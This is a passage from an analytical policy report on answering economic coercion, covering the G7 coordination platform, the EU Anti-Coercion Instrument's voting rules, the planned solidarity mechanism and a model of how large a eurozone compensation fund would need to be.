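Other Évian texts mentioned coercion more briefly. The leaders called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, according to Maine Mirror's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth*. In a declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they opposed using "force or coercion" to change the situation around Taiwan or in the disputed seas off China's coast. That phrase concerns territory more than trade.

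The foreign ministers were much more direct about China when they met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026. In their joint declaration (G7, 2026), they condemned China for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and dual-use components, and said they intended to keep taking action against countries that helped Russia. They also condemned Iran for obstructing shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and rejected any tolls there. 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that they saw growing Chinese activity east of Taiwan as a threat to freedom of navigation.

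G7 sanctions over the war in Ukraine show that member governments can name China and coordinate penalties. Their caution about mineral controls may stem more from the risk of losing their own supplies. If so, stockpiles and new suppliers might remove that caution, but better consultation procedures would not.

### When a member applies the pressure

While the trade ministers were condemning economic coercion in Paris in May 2026, President Trump was threatening one of the participants, the European Union. He said he would raise tariffs on EU-made cars from 15 to 25 percent because Brussels was not complying with the trade deal the two sides had reached at Turnberry in Scotland, according to Dawn's *G7 talks target critical minerals, with eye on China* (2026). EU lawmakers and governments were still negotiating the legislation to carry out the deal. Nicolas Forissier, the French minister who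 hosted the meeting, called Trump's comments "a call to keep moving forward".

A threat to raise tariffs unless the EU passes a law could meet the EU's definition of economic coercion. The United States could reply that it was only asking the EU to keep a bargain. It had also threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland, where it could not point to any such bargain.

The Hiroshima statement does not exempt G7 members from its call on "all countries" to refrain from coercion. But a government that wanted to use the Platform against American tariffs would have to make its case in a group that includes the United States. *Boosting economic security collaboration* (2026), a proposal from the European think tank ECFR, avoids this problem by recommending a G7 contact group that would deal only with coercion by "non-G7 actors". The United States would find such a group easier to accept,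 but the Europeans would be preparing to defend it against China without similar protection from American coercion.

Crebo-Rediker thinks the other G7 members should go ahead with or without Washington. She argues that Trump treats economic security as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations, and that "America First" may come to mean "America Alone". She would extend the Platform to trusted partners such as Australia, India and South Korea, and involve emerging economies in its design. Every member would adopt a national economic security strategy, so governments could compare threats and align their laws and counter-measures before a crisis.

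She would also anchor the Platform in the OECD, whose permanent staff could make up for the missing secretariat by continuing the work when presidencies and governments changed. The Évian leaders took a small step in that direction when they asked the OECD and IEA for early warnings about minerals. But the United States also belongs to the OECD, so this would not free the Platform from American influence. OECD economists could estimate what a Chinese export ban had cost Japan, but governments would still have to decide whether to impose a tariff in return.

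Without the United States, the other G7 members could still exchange warnings and lend each other minerals. A joint tariff threat would be weaker without the American market, although the EU now buys more from China than the United States does. A penalty for chip tampering would be weakened most, because a ban on chip sales would have little effect if Nvidia, an American company, could keep selling.

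By the usual rotation, the United States will take over the G7 presidency in 2027, and with it the presidency of the minerals Alliance. It has given no public indication of what it plans to do with the Platform. An American government that cared about chip enforcement could use the year to give the Platform staff and procedures. If Washington preferred to bargain with Beijing alone, as it did in autumn 2025, the other members would have to meet elsewhere.

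### Useful in private, or a forum without means?

Much of what the Platform was meant to do is best done in private. Coercion often takes the form of delays and unexplained refusals, and METI observes that governments can hardly challenge measures whose existence is difficult to prove. Suppose a German company's applications for gallium licences go unanswered. German officials cannot tell whether China's export office is overworked or punishing Germany. If Japan, France and Canada report that their companies' licences are arriving normally, punishment becomes a much more likely explanation. Governments would not publish such exchanges, because they involve trade secrets and could invite further pressure on the companies. The Platform may therefore work quite well as a channel for information despite its lack of public results.

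According to Asia Society's *Building Economic Resilience and Security in the Indo-Pacific Post G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Tatsuya Terazawa, who heads a Japanese energy research institute, welcomed the Platform soon after its launch. But he said it had been largely restricted to sharing information, and he wanted members to act together as well. Secrecy is a weaker excuse when the aim is deterrence, because a threat can deter only a government that knows about it. Diplomats may have privately warned Beijing of joint measures, but any such warnings did not stop China from extending its export controls from two metals in 2023 to rare earths in 2025 and to Japan's dual-use imports in 2026.

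The sceptics have the better case on deterrence, while the value of the consultation remains unknown. For a state considering a penalty for chip tampering, early warning could raise s a little by giving companies time to buy extra stock. Early warning would lower p, the chance of retaliation, only if the punished state expected joint measures to follow, and no G7 text since 2023 has given it a specific reason to expect them.

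The Platform's membership is also a poor fit for chip enforcement. The Netherlands, home of ASML, takes part only through the EU, and South Korea and Taiwan are outside the group. These are among the governments that a punished state would have most reason to threaten. Under the Hiroshima statement, the G7's members would decide at the time what support for them was appropriate.

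## The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument and its planned solidarity mechanism

Unlike the G7, the European Union has a common law against economic coercion. Regulation 2023/2675, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, came into force on 27 December 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was already planning it when China's dispute with Lithuania in late 2021 made it more urgent. The World Trade Organization (WTO) offered little help because its dispute system handles coercion only when the coercing country also breaks WTO rules, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*.

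As of November 2026, the EU does not appear to have used the instrument. ECFR's *Tough trade*, published in 2022 while the EU was still drafting the law, supported a strong instrument but warned that the instrument alone would not protect Europe. The Commission is now preparing a solidarity mechanism to help members that face coercion or retaliation.

### From complaint to counter-measures

An EU country cannot answer coercion with its own tariffs, because only the EU may make trade policy. If China stopped selling gallium to the Netherlands over a penalty for chip tampering, the Dutch would have to ask the EU to respond.

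The Commission can examine a foreign measure on its own initiative or at someone's request. Companies, trade unions and governments can send it evidence, but it does not have to open an examination, however good the evidence is.

If the Commission concludes that a measure is coercion, it proposes a formal finding to the Council, where the 27 member governments vote. The finding needs a qualified majority, which the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* defines as 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. At least 15 governments must therefore vote in favour, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

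The Commission then tells the coercing country to stop and offers talks, which may include mediation or international adjudication. If the talks fail, it drafts counter-measures and puts them to a committee of national representatives, which also votes by qualified majority. Without a qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it at that point but can amend it or take it to an appeal committee.

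| Stage | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | 4 months |
| Finding of coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Talks, and a check on whether counter-measures are justified | Commission | 6 months |
| Adoption of counter-measures | Commission, after a committee vote by qualified majority | None |
| Delay before they apply | Commission | 3 months |

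If every stage took its normal maximum, about 15 months would pass between the start of the examination and the first counter-measure. Within a month of China's measure against Nexperia, Volvo and Volkswagen had warned of factory closures.

The German Marshall Fund notes that the time limits are only indicative, so governments could slow the procedure or stop it. They could also speed it up, because the regulation sets no minimum length for any stage, and in urgent cases the Commission may skip the final warning to the coercing country.

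### What the EU could do in return

The EU regulation lists ten kinds of counter-measure. The EU could raise tariffs, limit imports or exports, or shut the coercing country's companies out of public contracts. It could restrict their services, investments, intellectual property and access to European banks and capital markets, and keep their chemicals and food off the EU market. Export limits may cover goods already under export control, so the EU could respond to a mineral ban by withholding more chipmaking equipment. It could also target individual companies, such as those majority-owned by the coercing government.

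Counter-measures must be proportionate and must not exceed the injury to the Union. If a mineral ban cost European companies €2 billion, the EU could not respond with measures that did €20 billion of damage. The Commission must also consider how grave the coercion is and which rights it violates. Even so, the coercing government can roughly estimate the most it stands to lose, and it may accept that loss if the policy it wants to change matters enough. This makes the instrument weaker as deterrence by punishment than its nickname, the "trade bazooka", implies.

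The Commission must also consult other countries that suffer the same coercion, and it may coordinate its response with theirs. The EU and Japan could therefore answer a ban on rare earths together, but the EU's share of the response would still have to stay within the limit.

The regulation provides no compensation fund for member states or their companies. The EU can demand that the coercing country repair the damage, and if it receives money, it may consider passing it on to the companies that suffered losses. But the payment would come from a government that had just refused to stop the coercion, so a company could hardly count on it. In the participation condition, the instrument might lower p, the chance of retaliation, but it leaves c, the share of losses that partners repay, at or near zero.

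### Greenland and other chances to use it

In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs unless they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, a territory of the Kingdom of Denmark. The tariffs would have started at 10 percent on 1 February and risen to 25 percent on 1 June. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to consider using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, while other governments preferred to negotiate first. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January, four days after making it.

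The threat fitted the EU's definition of coercion well, since it tied tariffs to a demand about territory. But the Commission had hardly any time to examine it, and even a fast procedure would not have hurt the United States that month, because when coercion consists of a threat, EU counter-measures apply only from the day the other country carries it out. Talk of using the instrument may have influenced Trump, but share prices had also fallen sharply and he had discussed Arctic security with NATO's secretary-general, so the episode is poor evidence that the instrument deters coercion.

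An American demand in November 2025 gave the EU more time. According to *US Coercion and EU Responses* (Schild 2025), U.S. commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules and to its competition cases against Google, Apple and Meta. Lutnick presented this as an offer, which a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can treat as ordinary bargaining. The EU's definition of coercion allows this choice because it depends on the purpose of a trade measure.

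Fear of retaliation is probably the main reason for the hesitation. Ruehling, writing for the Global Public Policy Institute, says member states see the need to protect European industry but fear China's response. Spain may be an example. The Daily Mirror's *Brussels to propose 'dedicated' tool to pull away from China* reports that Spain joined France and others in urging the Commission to strengthen the EU's defences against Chinese overcapacity, then distanced itself from the proposal amid Chinese threats.

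That February, The Perspective (2026) argued that the EU should respond to coercion even if this caused short-term losses that fell unequally on its members, because defending their common sovereignty mattered more. A government that expects to bear most of those losses may agree with the principle and still vote against applying it.

### Twenty-seven episodes and no ready majority

Lukas Schaupp, a researcher at the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), measured how unequally economic coercion falls on EU members in GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published on 2 November 2026. For each of 27 publicly documented episodes since 2016, his team identified the countries that were directly targeted or particularly exposed. The broadest episode involved seven countries, fewer than the 15 needed for a finding, and 12 of the 27 members do not appear in the data.

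No single case of coercion has therefore hit enough countries for them to obtain a finding by themselves. Even in the broadest case, at least eight governments with little direct stake would have had to vote in favour. If coercion hit only one country, 14 others would have to vote with it. Excluding the 12 absent countries, 15 suffered coercion at some point in the decade. If all 15 voted together, they would only just reach the required number of states, and they would still have to represent 65 percent of the population.

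These figures show who was hurt, not how governments voted. Unaffected governments may still vote in favour because they want the same help later or worry that successful coercion of one member will encourage more. EU members also share a single market, so a Chinese measure against Dutch chips can close a German car plant, as the Nexperia dispute nearly did. Schaupp shows that a finding needs solidarity from countries that were not hit, but not that they would refuse it.

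The dataset also covers only public episodes, so it would miss a country that quietly dropped a policy after a private warning. Some of the 12 absent countries may have avoided decisions that China or another power would punish. If so, they might fear retaliation more than their record suggests, and be less willing to vote for a finding.

The Council's usual practice gives some idea of how a close vote would go. A review in *EU Analytics* found that a government voted no in only two of the 16 public votes in October 2026 (von Ondarza 2026). Germany was outvoted once and Spain once, so the other governments are prepared to overrule a large member. But consensus is clearly the norm, and under the regulation, the Commission is to seek counter-measures with the widest possible support. Governments may therefore want considerably more than 15 votes before they accuse China or the United States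 of coercion.

The European Parliament seems readier for a confrontation. On 7 October it voted 454 to 86, with 110 abstentions, for a tougher China policy, von Ondarza reports. However, the Parliament has no vote on whether a particular measure is coercion, and the Commission only has to keep it informed.

### Letting the Commission make the finding

Schaupp thinks governments vote on coercion too early. A finding of coercion does not itself penalise the coercing country, but ministers already have its possible retaliation in mind when they vote on one. GTPO proposes that the Commission make the finding itself, while member states keep control over counter-measures. Political control would increase as the EU came closer to imposing them.

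He would also limit the Commission's discretion to ignore signs of coercion. Where those signs can be measured, the Commission would have to open an examination based on published indicators, much as EU trade defence works for unfairly cheap imports. One indicator might be a sudden collapse in one member's exports to China while its neighbours' exports held steady. Urgent cases would move faster, and members would help cushion losses that fell mainly on a few countries or industries.

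The proposal would help small countries most. Lithuania or the Netherlands would no longer need 14 other governments to confirm that somebody was coercing it. The Commission could also base its finding on the evidence, without asking each government how much trade it was prepared to risk. A chip governance coalition could similarly leave the finding of tampering to inspectors and the penalty to governments.

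But a finding can do political harm even if it does no economic harm. China might retaliate against the accusation itself, and the members that suffered would have had no vote on whether to make it. If governments then rejected counter-measures, the EU would have declared that a member was being coerced and done nothing about it, which could embarrass it more than saying nothing. Even if the finding were transferred, the committee that approves counter-measures would still need a qualified majority, unless an appeal committee let the draft through, and the unequal losses in Schaupp's data would affect that vote too.

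A coercing government could avoid triggering the indicators by keeping its measures just below a published threshold. The harm would be limited, because the indicators would trigger only an examination, and the Commission could still open one without them.

The Council and the Parliament would both have to pass the reform as new legislation, so governments would have to give up a power they chose to keep when they agreed to the regulation in 2023. The Commission must review the regulation by 27 December 2028. That review would be a natural occasion for the change, though a late one for anyone worried about retaliation in 2027.

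### A rapid-response tool from France and Germany

In early October 2026 France and Germany sent the Commission a non-paper (an informal proposal circulated for discussion) asking for stronger measures against distorted trade. The request included a rapid-response measure that would let the EU retaliate when another country used trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Germany had long been reluctant to support such tools (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, *Europe needs new trade tools*, 2026). At a summit on 15 and 16 October, EU leaders asked the Commission to make effective use of its existing trade instruments and urgently add new ones.

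Zurstrassen and Schaupp support new tools for reducing dependence on single suppliers and for investigating state-driven overcapacity, which existing trade law handles badly. For coercion, they argue that the EU already has the tools it needs and lacks only the agreement to use them. In a separate paper, Schaupp adds that a faster Anti-Coercion Instrument could do much of what France and Germany want.

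They are right that a new law would not make governments less afraid of China. If the rapid-response tool also needed 15 governments to vote in favour, it could fail for the same reason. Letting the Commission act first and requiring a majority of governments to stop it would help more, but governments would lose control that many of them value. New instruments may also not be ready until well into 2027.

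Meanwhile, the EU negotiated with China, which agreed on 9 October to limit its exports of hybrid cars to the EU. The talks also produced more predictable licensing for rare earths. Zurstrassen and Schaupp attribute the car agreement to dialogue backed by credible leverage. But by 5 November China was threatening to retaliate over another planned EU tool, a "kill-switch" to protect the EU market from a surge of cheap Chinese goods, according to Euronews' *China threatens EU with retaliation as EU mulls “kill-switch”* (2026).

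### DiversifyEU and the solidarity mechanism

The European policy think tank cep recommended financial mechanisms before the current plan, to pay those whom foreign coercion hits disproportionately hard. It expected such payments to make EU members more willing to agree on a response, which is also the purpose of c in the participation condition.

In July 2026 the Commission was developing a "solidarity instrument" to support companies that moved critical supplies away from China and to soften the effects of any Chinese retaliation, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Star's *European Union warns funding needed for de-risking push* (2026). GTPO reports that by November the Commission had announced a solidarity mechanism for member states facing economic coercion or trade retaliation, which it planned to present in December alongside DiversifyEU.

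DiversifyEU is the Commission's initiative to reduce dependence on single supplier countries. In June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a law that would require companies to diversify their sources of key supplies (Blenkinsop and Van Campenhout, *EU to propose diversification law to drive de-risking from China*, 2026). On 30 September, the Commission gave businesses four weeks to submit evidence (The Brussels Times, *EU opens call to tackle supply chain vulnerabilities tied to dependency risks*, 2026).

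The request for evidence contained so little detail that it annoyed the trade analyst Sam Lowe, who had to guess at the plan's contents in *Displacement Activity* (Lowe, 2026). He expected a duty to keep at least three suppliers of certain inputs when one foreign country provided, say, 40 percent or more of the EU's supply. He also expected automatic tariffs when one country's share of the market passed a set limit, and money for companies hurt by the push to diversify.

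As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published DiversifyEU or the solidarity mechanism, so several questions that will determine how useful the mechanism would be to an enforcing state are still open.

It is unclear who could apply for the money. The July report mentioned companies, while the November announcement mentioned member states. Both could be right if governments received the money and passed it on to companies. But a mechanism limited to the coerced state would have left out the foreign carmakers that ran short of Nexperia's chips.

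Another question is what the money would pay for. Helping a company find a second supplier before a crisis raises s, the share of the loss that a country avoids. Repaying the company's losses afterwards raises c. These two uses would compete for a fixed budget. Companies can apply for diversification money every year, whether or not any retaliation occurs, so without a separate reserve little might be left when a member was hit. The payments Lowe imagined would not cover retaliation, because they were for companies harmed by the EU's own diversification rules.

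If payments depended on a formal finding under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a member would again need the votes of 15 governments and could wait more than six months for them. The announced wording mentions trade retaliation separately from coercion, which may mean that the Commission wants to avoid that requirement. Such wording would let a state that punished chip tampering apply for help without first having to show that China's response was coercive rather than legitimate.

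The legal form is also uncertain. According to the request for evidence that Lowe quotes, the Commission will first publish a Communication, a policy document without the force of law, setting out new measures that include a trade instrument. If the solidarity mechanism appeared only in the Communication, the Parliament and the governments might still have to agree on a law and a budget before anyone was paid.

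### Objections from Beijing and the fight over money

Chinese experts criticised the mechanism within a day of the first report. Jian Junbo of Fudan University said it had a strong protectionist undertone, according to *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Other experts in the article said real solidarity would mean giving companies a stable environment for trade with China. Zhang Jian, of a Beijing institute for international relations, argued that decoupling and confrontation would not make Europe more competitive, as quoted in *EU entwickelt angeblich „Solidaritätsinstrument“ im Handelsstreit mit China* (王, 2026). The same article criticised the timing, since the EU and China had held the first meeting of a new consultation body on trade and investment on 29 June.

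The objection has some force against diversification, which takes business from Chinese suppliers even if China never restricts its exports, but much less against compensation for retaliation, which would cost China nothing and be paid only if China retaliated.

DiversifyEU could provoke the retaliation that the solidarity mechanism is meant to soften. PubAffairs Bruxelles warns that China could use regulations it issued in April to punish companies with business there for obeying an EU rule to buy from several suppliers. A European carmaker might then have to choose between a fine at home and sanctions in its largest foreign market. A compensation scheme would need a rule on whether the carmaker's lost sales in China counted.

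The main obstacle within the EU is funding the mechanism while governments are quarrelling over the Union's next multiyear budget, which starts in 2028. Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, the French version of Schaupp's paper, calls for members to share the costs of retaliation fairly, but a country that has never suffered coercion may see this as a payment to its richer, more exposed neighbours. That country would also be insuring itself, though against a risk it may consider small.

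Governments also do not know how much money they would be promising. The people who described the plan in July could not estimate the cost, because it would depend partly on the scale of China's response, but The Star reported that it could be significant. A finance minister can limit the risk by capping the fund, but a lower cap gives exposed members less protection to count on when they decide whether to join a penalty.

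## How large a compensation fund must be: a calculation for the eurozone

A model by Joseph Kopecky, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, gives some idea of what the EU's planned solidarity mechanism might cost. In *E Pluribus Euro* (2026), he calculates how much money the eurozone would need to keep its members behind a common trade policy if the United States or China offered each of them a separate deal. If both applied pressure at once, satisfying every member would take 1.12 percent of eurozone GDP, or €157 billion. Securing only enough votes would take 0.33 percent, or €46 billion.

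### The price of staying

Suppose the United States puts a 20 percent tariff on all EU exports, and the EU answers with the same tariff on American goods. Washington then offers to exempt any single country that abandons the EU's position. Each government compares its country's welfare if it stays with the others, W_common, with its welfare if it alone takes the deal, W_separate. Welfare here means real income, or what people's incomes can buy. The smallest payment that keeps the country from leaving is

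**F = max(W_separate − W_common, 0).**

The payment is zero if the country already prefers to stay. Kopecky calculates the size of the fund by multiplying each country's percentage payment by its share of eurozone GDP and adding up the results.

In the participation condition, F is the amount by which the costs of taking part exceed the benefits, B, once the coercion has begun. Kopecky counts only income, but a government may also value not giving in. That value would belong in B, so the government might stay for less compensation.

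The trade figures come from a database that records what each industry in each country bought from every other in 2014. Kopecky groups them into 10 sectors and 23 economies: 20 eurozone members, the United States, China and the rest of the world. A tariff makes American goods more expensive, and how much buyers switch to other suppliers depends on the sector's trade elasticity, which is 4 in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. If American suppliers had 10 percent of a European market in that sector, a 20 percent tariff would multiply their weight in it by 1.2⁻⁴, or 0.48, and their share would fall to about 5 percent if no other prices changed.

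Other prices do change, because dearer American chemicals raise costs for the European factories that use them, and then for those factories' customers. Kopecky therefore recalculates costs, prices, trade shares and wages hundreds of times until they are consistent with one another. For the American tariff with EU retaliation, the results for some of the members are:

| Member | Welfare, common response (%) | Welfare, separate deal (%) | Gap (points) | Share of eurozone GDP (%) | Adds to fund (% of eurozone GDP) |
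|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −3.33 | +0.72 | 4.06 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Luxembourg | −2.54 | +1.23 | 3.77 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Germany | −0.71 | +0.08 | 0.79 | 28.2 | 0.22 |
| Netherlands | −0.71 | +0.07 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| France | −0.50 | +0.02 | 0.52 | 20.0 | 0.11 |
| Italy | −0.41 | +0.05 | 0.45 | 16.3 | 0.07 |
| Spain | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| Greece | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 0 |

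Every member except Greece would prefer a separate deal. Ireland has the largest gap because multinational drug and technology companies export so much from there to the United States. Germany's gap is moderate, but its economy is so large that it adds the most to the total. The fund would have to be 0.69 percent of eurozone GDP, or €97 billion.

In the Chinese scenario, China halves its exports of critical minerals to the EU and cuts its semiconductor exports by 30 percent, and the EU puts a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The fund would need 0.44 percent, or €62 billion. The Netherlands has the largest gap, 1.23 points, and would alone need about €11.5 billion. If the American and Chinese measures were imposed at the same time, the fund would need roughly the sum of the two amounts, because the measures affect different industries.

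The Chinese figure is less reliable. The sector labelled "critical minerals" covers all mining but leaves out refined gallium and finished magnets, which trade statistics count as manufactured goods. The model also gives electronics an elasticity of 8, the highest of any sector, which assumes that buyers can easily replace Chinese chips. Carmakers that depended on Nexperia could not replace its chips for months, so the model probably understates the damage from a sudden stop in supply.

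### Paying for the EU's own retaliation

About a third of the €97 billion would cover the effects of the EU's own counter-tariff. If the EU did not retaliate against the American tariff, the fund would need only 0.47 percent of GDP. A counter-tariff makes American parts and materials more expensive for European companies, and it hurts most where trade with the United States is heaviest. In the Chinese scenario, retaliation raises the required fund from about 0.27 to 0.44 percent of GDP.

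Kopecky also calculates which separate deals would suit Washington best. For 19 members, Washington would offer no concession. The United States could keep its full tariff on these countries, and they would still gain by dropping the EU's counter-tariff. If Washington offered these deals, the fund would need 0.25 percent, or €35 billion.

An EU member cannot lawfully drop a common tariff. Kopecky acknowledges this and uses the gap to measure how much a government would want to block, delay or weaken the policy. Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to abandon, because the Dutch government adopted its own in 2023 and could relax them itself.

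Retaliation also makes the eurozone poorer at first, raising its welfare loss from 0.45 to 0.61 percent. It may still be worthwhile as a threat, because it would reduce American welfare by 0.25 percent, about as much as the American tariff itself does. If Washington halved its tariff in return for an end to the retaliation, the eurozone's loss would shrink to 0.28 percent. These figures imply that, when the tariff is otherwise certain, threatening retaliation is worthwhile only if the threat prevents the tariff at least 26 percent of the time. Kopecky does not estimate how often it would.

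The choice of counter-measure also affects how much each side loses. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf 2026) uses a different trade model, in which China restricts its exports of high-tech equipment. If the EU responds with equal restrictions on its own high-tech exports, it loses more than China does. Tariffs on simpler Chinese industrial goods have larger effects on incomes, but China bears the heaviest loss. Choosing the target well could therefore strengthen the threat without reducing the cost of compensation.

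### Why the money has to be borrowed

The EU could not fill the fund by moving money between members. If two countries each need a payment of 1 to stay, taking 1 from one to pay the other leaves the payer needing 2. In the American scenario, only Greece could contribute, and only about €0.1 billion before it too preferred to leave. Kopecky concludes that the EU would have to borrow jointly and pay each member according to how much it needs to stay. Paying every member the same percentage of GDP would cost about €570 billion, because the rate would have to match the 4.06 percent that Ireland needs.

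The members would still have to repay the debt. If they repaid it in proportion to GDP, France would receive 0.52 percent of its GDP and later repay 0.69 percent plus interest. Kopecky replies that governments feel the pressure when the tariff takes effect, whereas repaying €97 billion over 30 years at 3 percent interest would cost less than 0.04 percent of GDP a year.

This reply assumes that ministers largely ignore future costs, although elsewhere in the paper they weigh future losses before deciding whether to leave. A better argument for joint debt is that if a member must repay its share whether it stays or leaves, the repayment hardly affects its choice, while the compensation goes only to members that stay. Joint borrowing can then keep members together even if they think far ahead.

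The €97 billion also covers only one year. The model measures annual income, so the fund would need the same amount again for each further year the tariffs lasted. After four years the EU would have borrowed almost €390 billion, and repayments would take about 0.14 percent of GDP a year.

NextGenerationEU, the EU recovery programme financed by joint borrowing, was larger, at €750 billion over 2021–2026. EPC's *More common European borrowing is inevitable* predicts that the cost of rebuilding Ukraine will make joint borrowing necessary. Dorrucci and Rossi (2026) think that progress will depend more on political will, fiscal discipline and mutual trust than on legal design. Kopecky proposes that governments approve the borrowing in advance and let a qualifying shock trigger it automatically. The borrowing would cost almost nothing until then.

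Compensating for narrower coercion might not require borrowing. GTPO found no episode since 2016 that hit more than seven EU members, whereas Kopecky's scenarios affect nearly every member. If China targeted only the Netherlands and the EU did not retaliate, most other members would have little reason to want a separate deal. They could then compensate the Dutch out of ordinary contributions.

### Paying only for enough votes

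The €157 billion needed in the worst case would satisfy every member, but EU trade policy does not require everyone's consent. Kopecky reduces the sum in two steps:

| Who has to be paid | American tariff | Chinese restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member that prefers a separate deal | €97 billion (0.69%) | €62 billion (0.44%) | €157 billion (1.12%) |
| The same, if the EU can withhold existing funds | €92 billion (0.66%) | €56 billion (0.40%) | €149 billion (1.06%) |
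| Only enough of them to win the vote | €26 billion (0.18%) | €19 billion (0.13%) | €46 billion (0.33%) |

In the first step, the EU threatens to withhold money it already pays. This raises D, the cost that partners impose on a member for staying out. Eleven of the 20 members receive more from the EU budget than they contribute, and most of them would lose more from a cut than they could gain from a separate deal. The EU already links budget payments to rule-of-law standards, which Kopecky cites as a precedent. But the threat does not work on Germany, France, Italy or the Netherlands, because they pay in more than they get back.

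The second step applies the EU's voting rule, which lets four or more governments block a decision if they represent at least 35 percent of the EU's population. The EU therefore only has to pay enough large countries to bring the remaining opponents below 35 percent. When both shocks happen together, the cheapest way to do this is to pay France, Italy and Spain. Germany would be outvoted and receive nothing, but its share of the repayments would be about €13 billion.

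Kopecky checks whether the governments in favour represent enough of the population, but not whether they number at least 15 of the 27, which the rule also requires. The omission matters in a version of the American scenario in which the EU cannot withhold existing funds. Kopecky would then pay Germany, Italy and Spain, also at a cost of €46 billion, but only 11 governments would be in favour. Winning over four of the smallest members as well would bring the total to 15 and cost a few hundred million euros more.

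A cheaper group is possible. The country figures in Kopecky's appendix imply that the EU could pay France and Portugal instead of Germany, add three very small members to reach 15 votes, and spend only about €30 billion.

The €46 billion for both shocks passes the 15-vote test only if the seven EU countries that Kopecky places outside the eurozone support the policy without being paid. Poland has about 8 percent of the EU's population, so its refusal alone would raise the opponents' share of the population above 35 percent. Kopecky considers a Polish refusal unlikely because Poland sends 73 percent of its exports to the rest of the EU and only 2 percent to the United States.

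### When governments think ahead

A government may also stay without payment if it fears what its partners would do after it left. Kopecky represents this as a game that repeats in every period, with three quantities:

- Δ (delta) is the one-period gain from a separate deal, W_separate − W_common.
- V is what the member loses in every later period if its partners shut it out, compared with staying.
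- β (beta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next period relative to the present one.

A member that leaves gains Δ once and then loses V in every later period. It stays without payment if

**β ≥ Δ / (Δ + V).**

If β is lower, the payment it needs in each period is

**(1 − β)Δ − βV.**

For example, let Δ = 1 and V = 0.25. The threshold for β is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. At β = 0.5, the member needs a payment of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 per period to make staying worth as much as leaving. Leaving brings 1 now and later losses worth 0.25 today, a net gain of 0.75. A payment of 0.375 in every period is also worth 0.75 today.

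The size of the fund the eurozone would need depends almost entirely on V. Kopecky first assumes that a defector would face a 5 percent tariff and 25 percent higher non-tariff barriers in its trade with EU partners. V would then be 3.4 points for Ireland and 4.7 for Germany, and no member would need a payment if β were at least 0.55. Most governments presumably value next year at more than 55 percent of this one, so the fund would be unnecessary. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, where Kopecky writes that cooperation requires payments even when governments weight the future heavily.

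The introduction is right only if the punishment is much weaker. A much weaker punishment is realistic, because the EU has no ready way to exclude a member from its market over a trade deal. If the EU can only withhold existing funds, V is zero for the nine members that pay in more than they receive. These members account for 94 percent of the €97 billion, and without payment they would not stay in at any level of patience below β = 1.

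Even then, the formula may understate what they need, because it assumes a separate deal brings a gain for only one period. A government that expected to keep its exemption for years would want the full Δ each year.

### How far to trust the figures

Kopecky's estimate of 0.69 percent of GDP assumes that a defector gets a complete exemption from the American tariff and suffers no penalty from its partners. Both assumptions raise the estimate. If the separate deal left a 10 percent tariff in place, the fund would need 0.41 percent of GDP. If a defector lost 10 percent of its gains from the EU's single market, the fund would need 0.52 percent, and if it lost 30 percent, the fund would need only 0.18 percent.

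The second assumption also weakens Kopecky's claim that a deeper single market would barely change the size of the fund needed. In the main model, removing a quarter of the remaining trade barriers between members raises the fund only from 0.69 to about 0.70 percent. But defectors in that model keep their access to the single market, so deepening it gives them little reason to stay.

Deeper integration has a larger effect on the required payment in a simpler two-member version of the model. The payment falls by 40 percent, from 0.80 percent of welfare when trade costs between members are high to 0.48 percent when they are low.

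That two-member version has another problem. A member should want to leave when its trade exposure to the coercing power exceeds a threshold. Kopecky reports a threshold of 14.39 and an actual exposure of 0.15, but exposure is a share of trade and cannot exceed 1. If 14.39 is a percentage, the member's 15 percent is just above the threshold and it should need almost no payment, yet Kopecky lists 0.64 percent. If 14.39 is not a percentage, the member is far below the threshold and should need no payment. The eurozone totals do not depend on this number.

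The data are another source of error. When Kopecky applied the model to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of 1994, its results were fairly close to those of an earlier study that used the same 1993 data. With 2014 data, the estimated gains were several times larger. Kopecky's appendix therefore also divides the eurozone results by three, which gives cautious estimates of €32 billion for the American tariff and €52 billion for both shocks. Switching to 2018 trade data, however, changed the totals by less than 12 percent.

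### What a looser coalition would lack

The method would work for a chip governance coalition, since each government could still compare a common penalty with a separate deal. But the coalition would have no single market from which to exclude a member that made a separate deal, so V would be close to zero unless the members agreed on some other punishment. Such a deal would probably also be legal.

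The coalition would also have no common budget, so it could not withhold existing payments. Lenders would want to know who would repay them if a member left. *Towards a next generation of joint borrowing in Europe* (Dorrucci and Rossi, 2026) describes how a "coalition of the willing" could make progress through ad hoc agreements between governments. A compensation agreement of this kind would have to bind members even after they leave.

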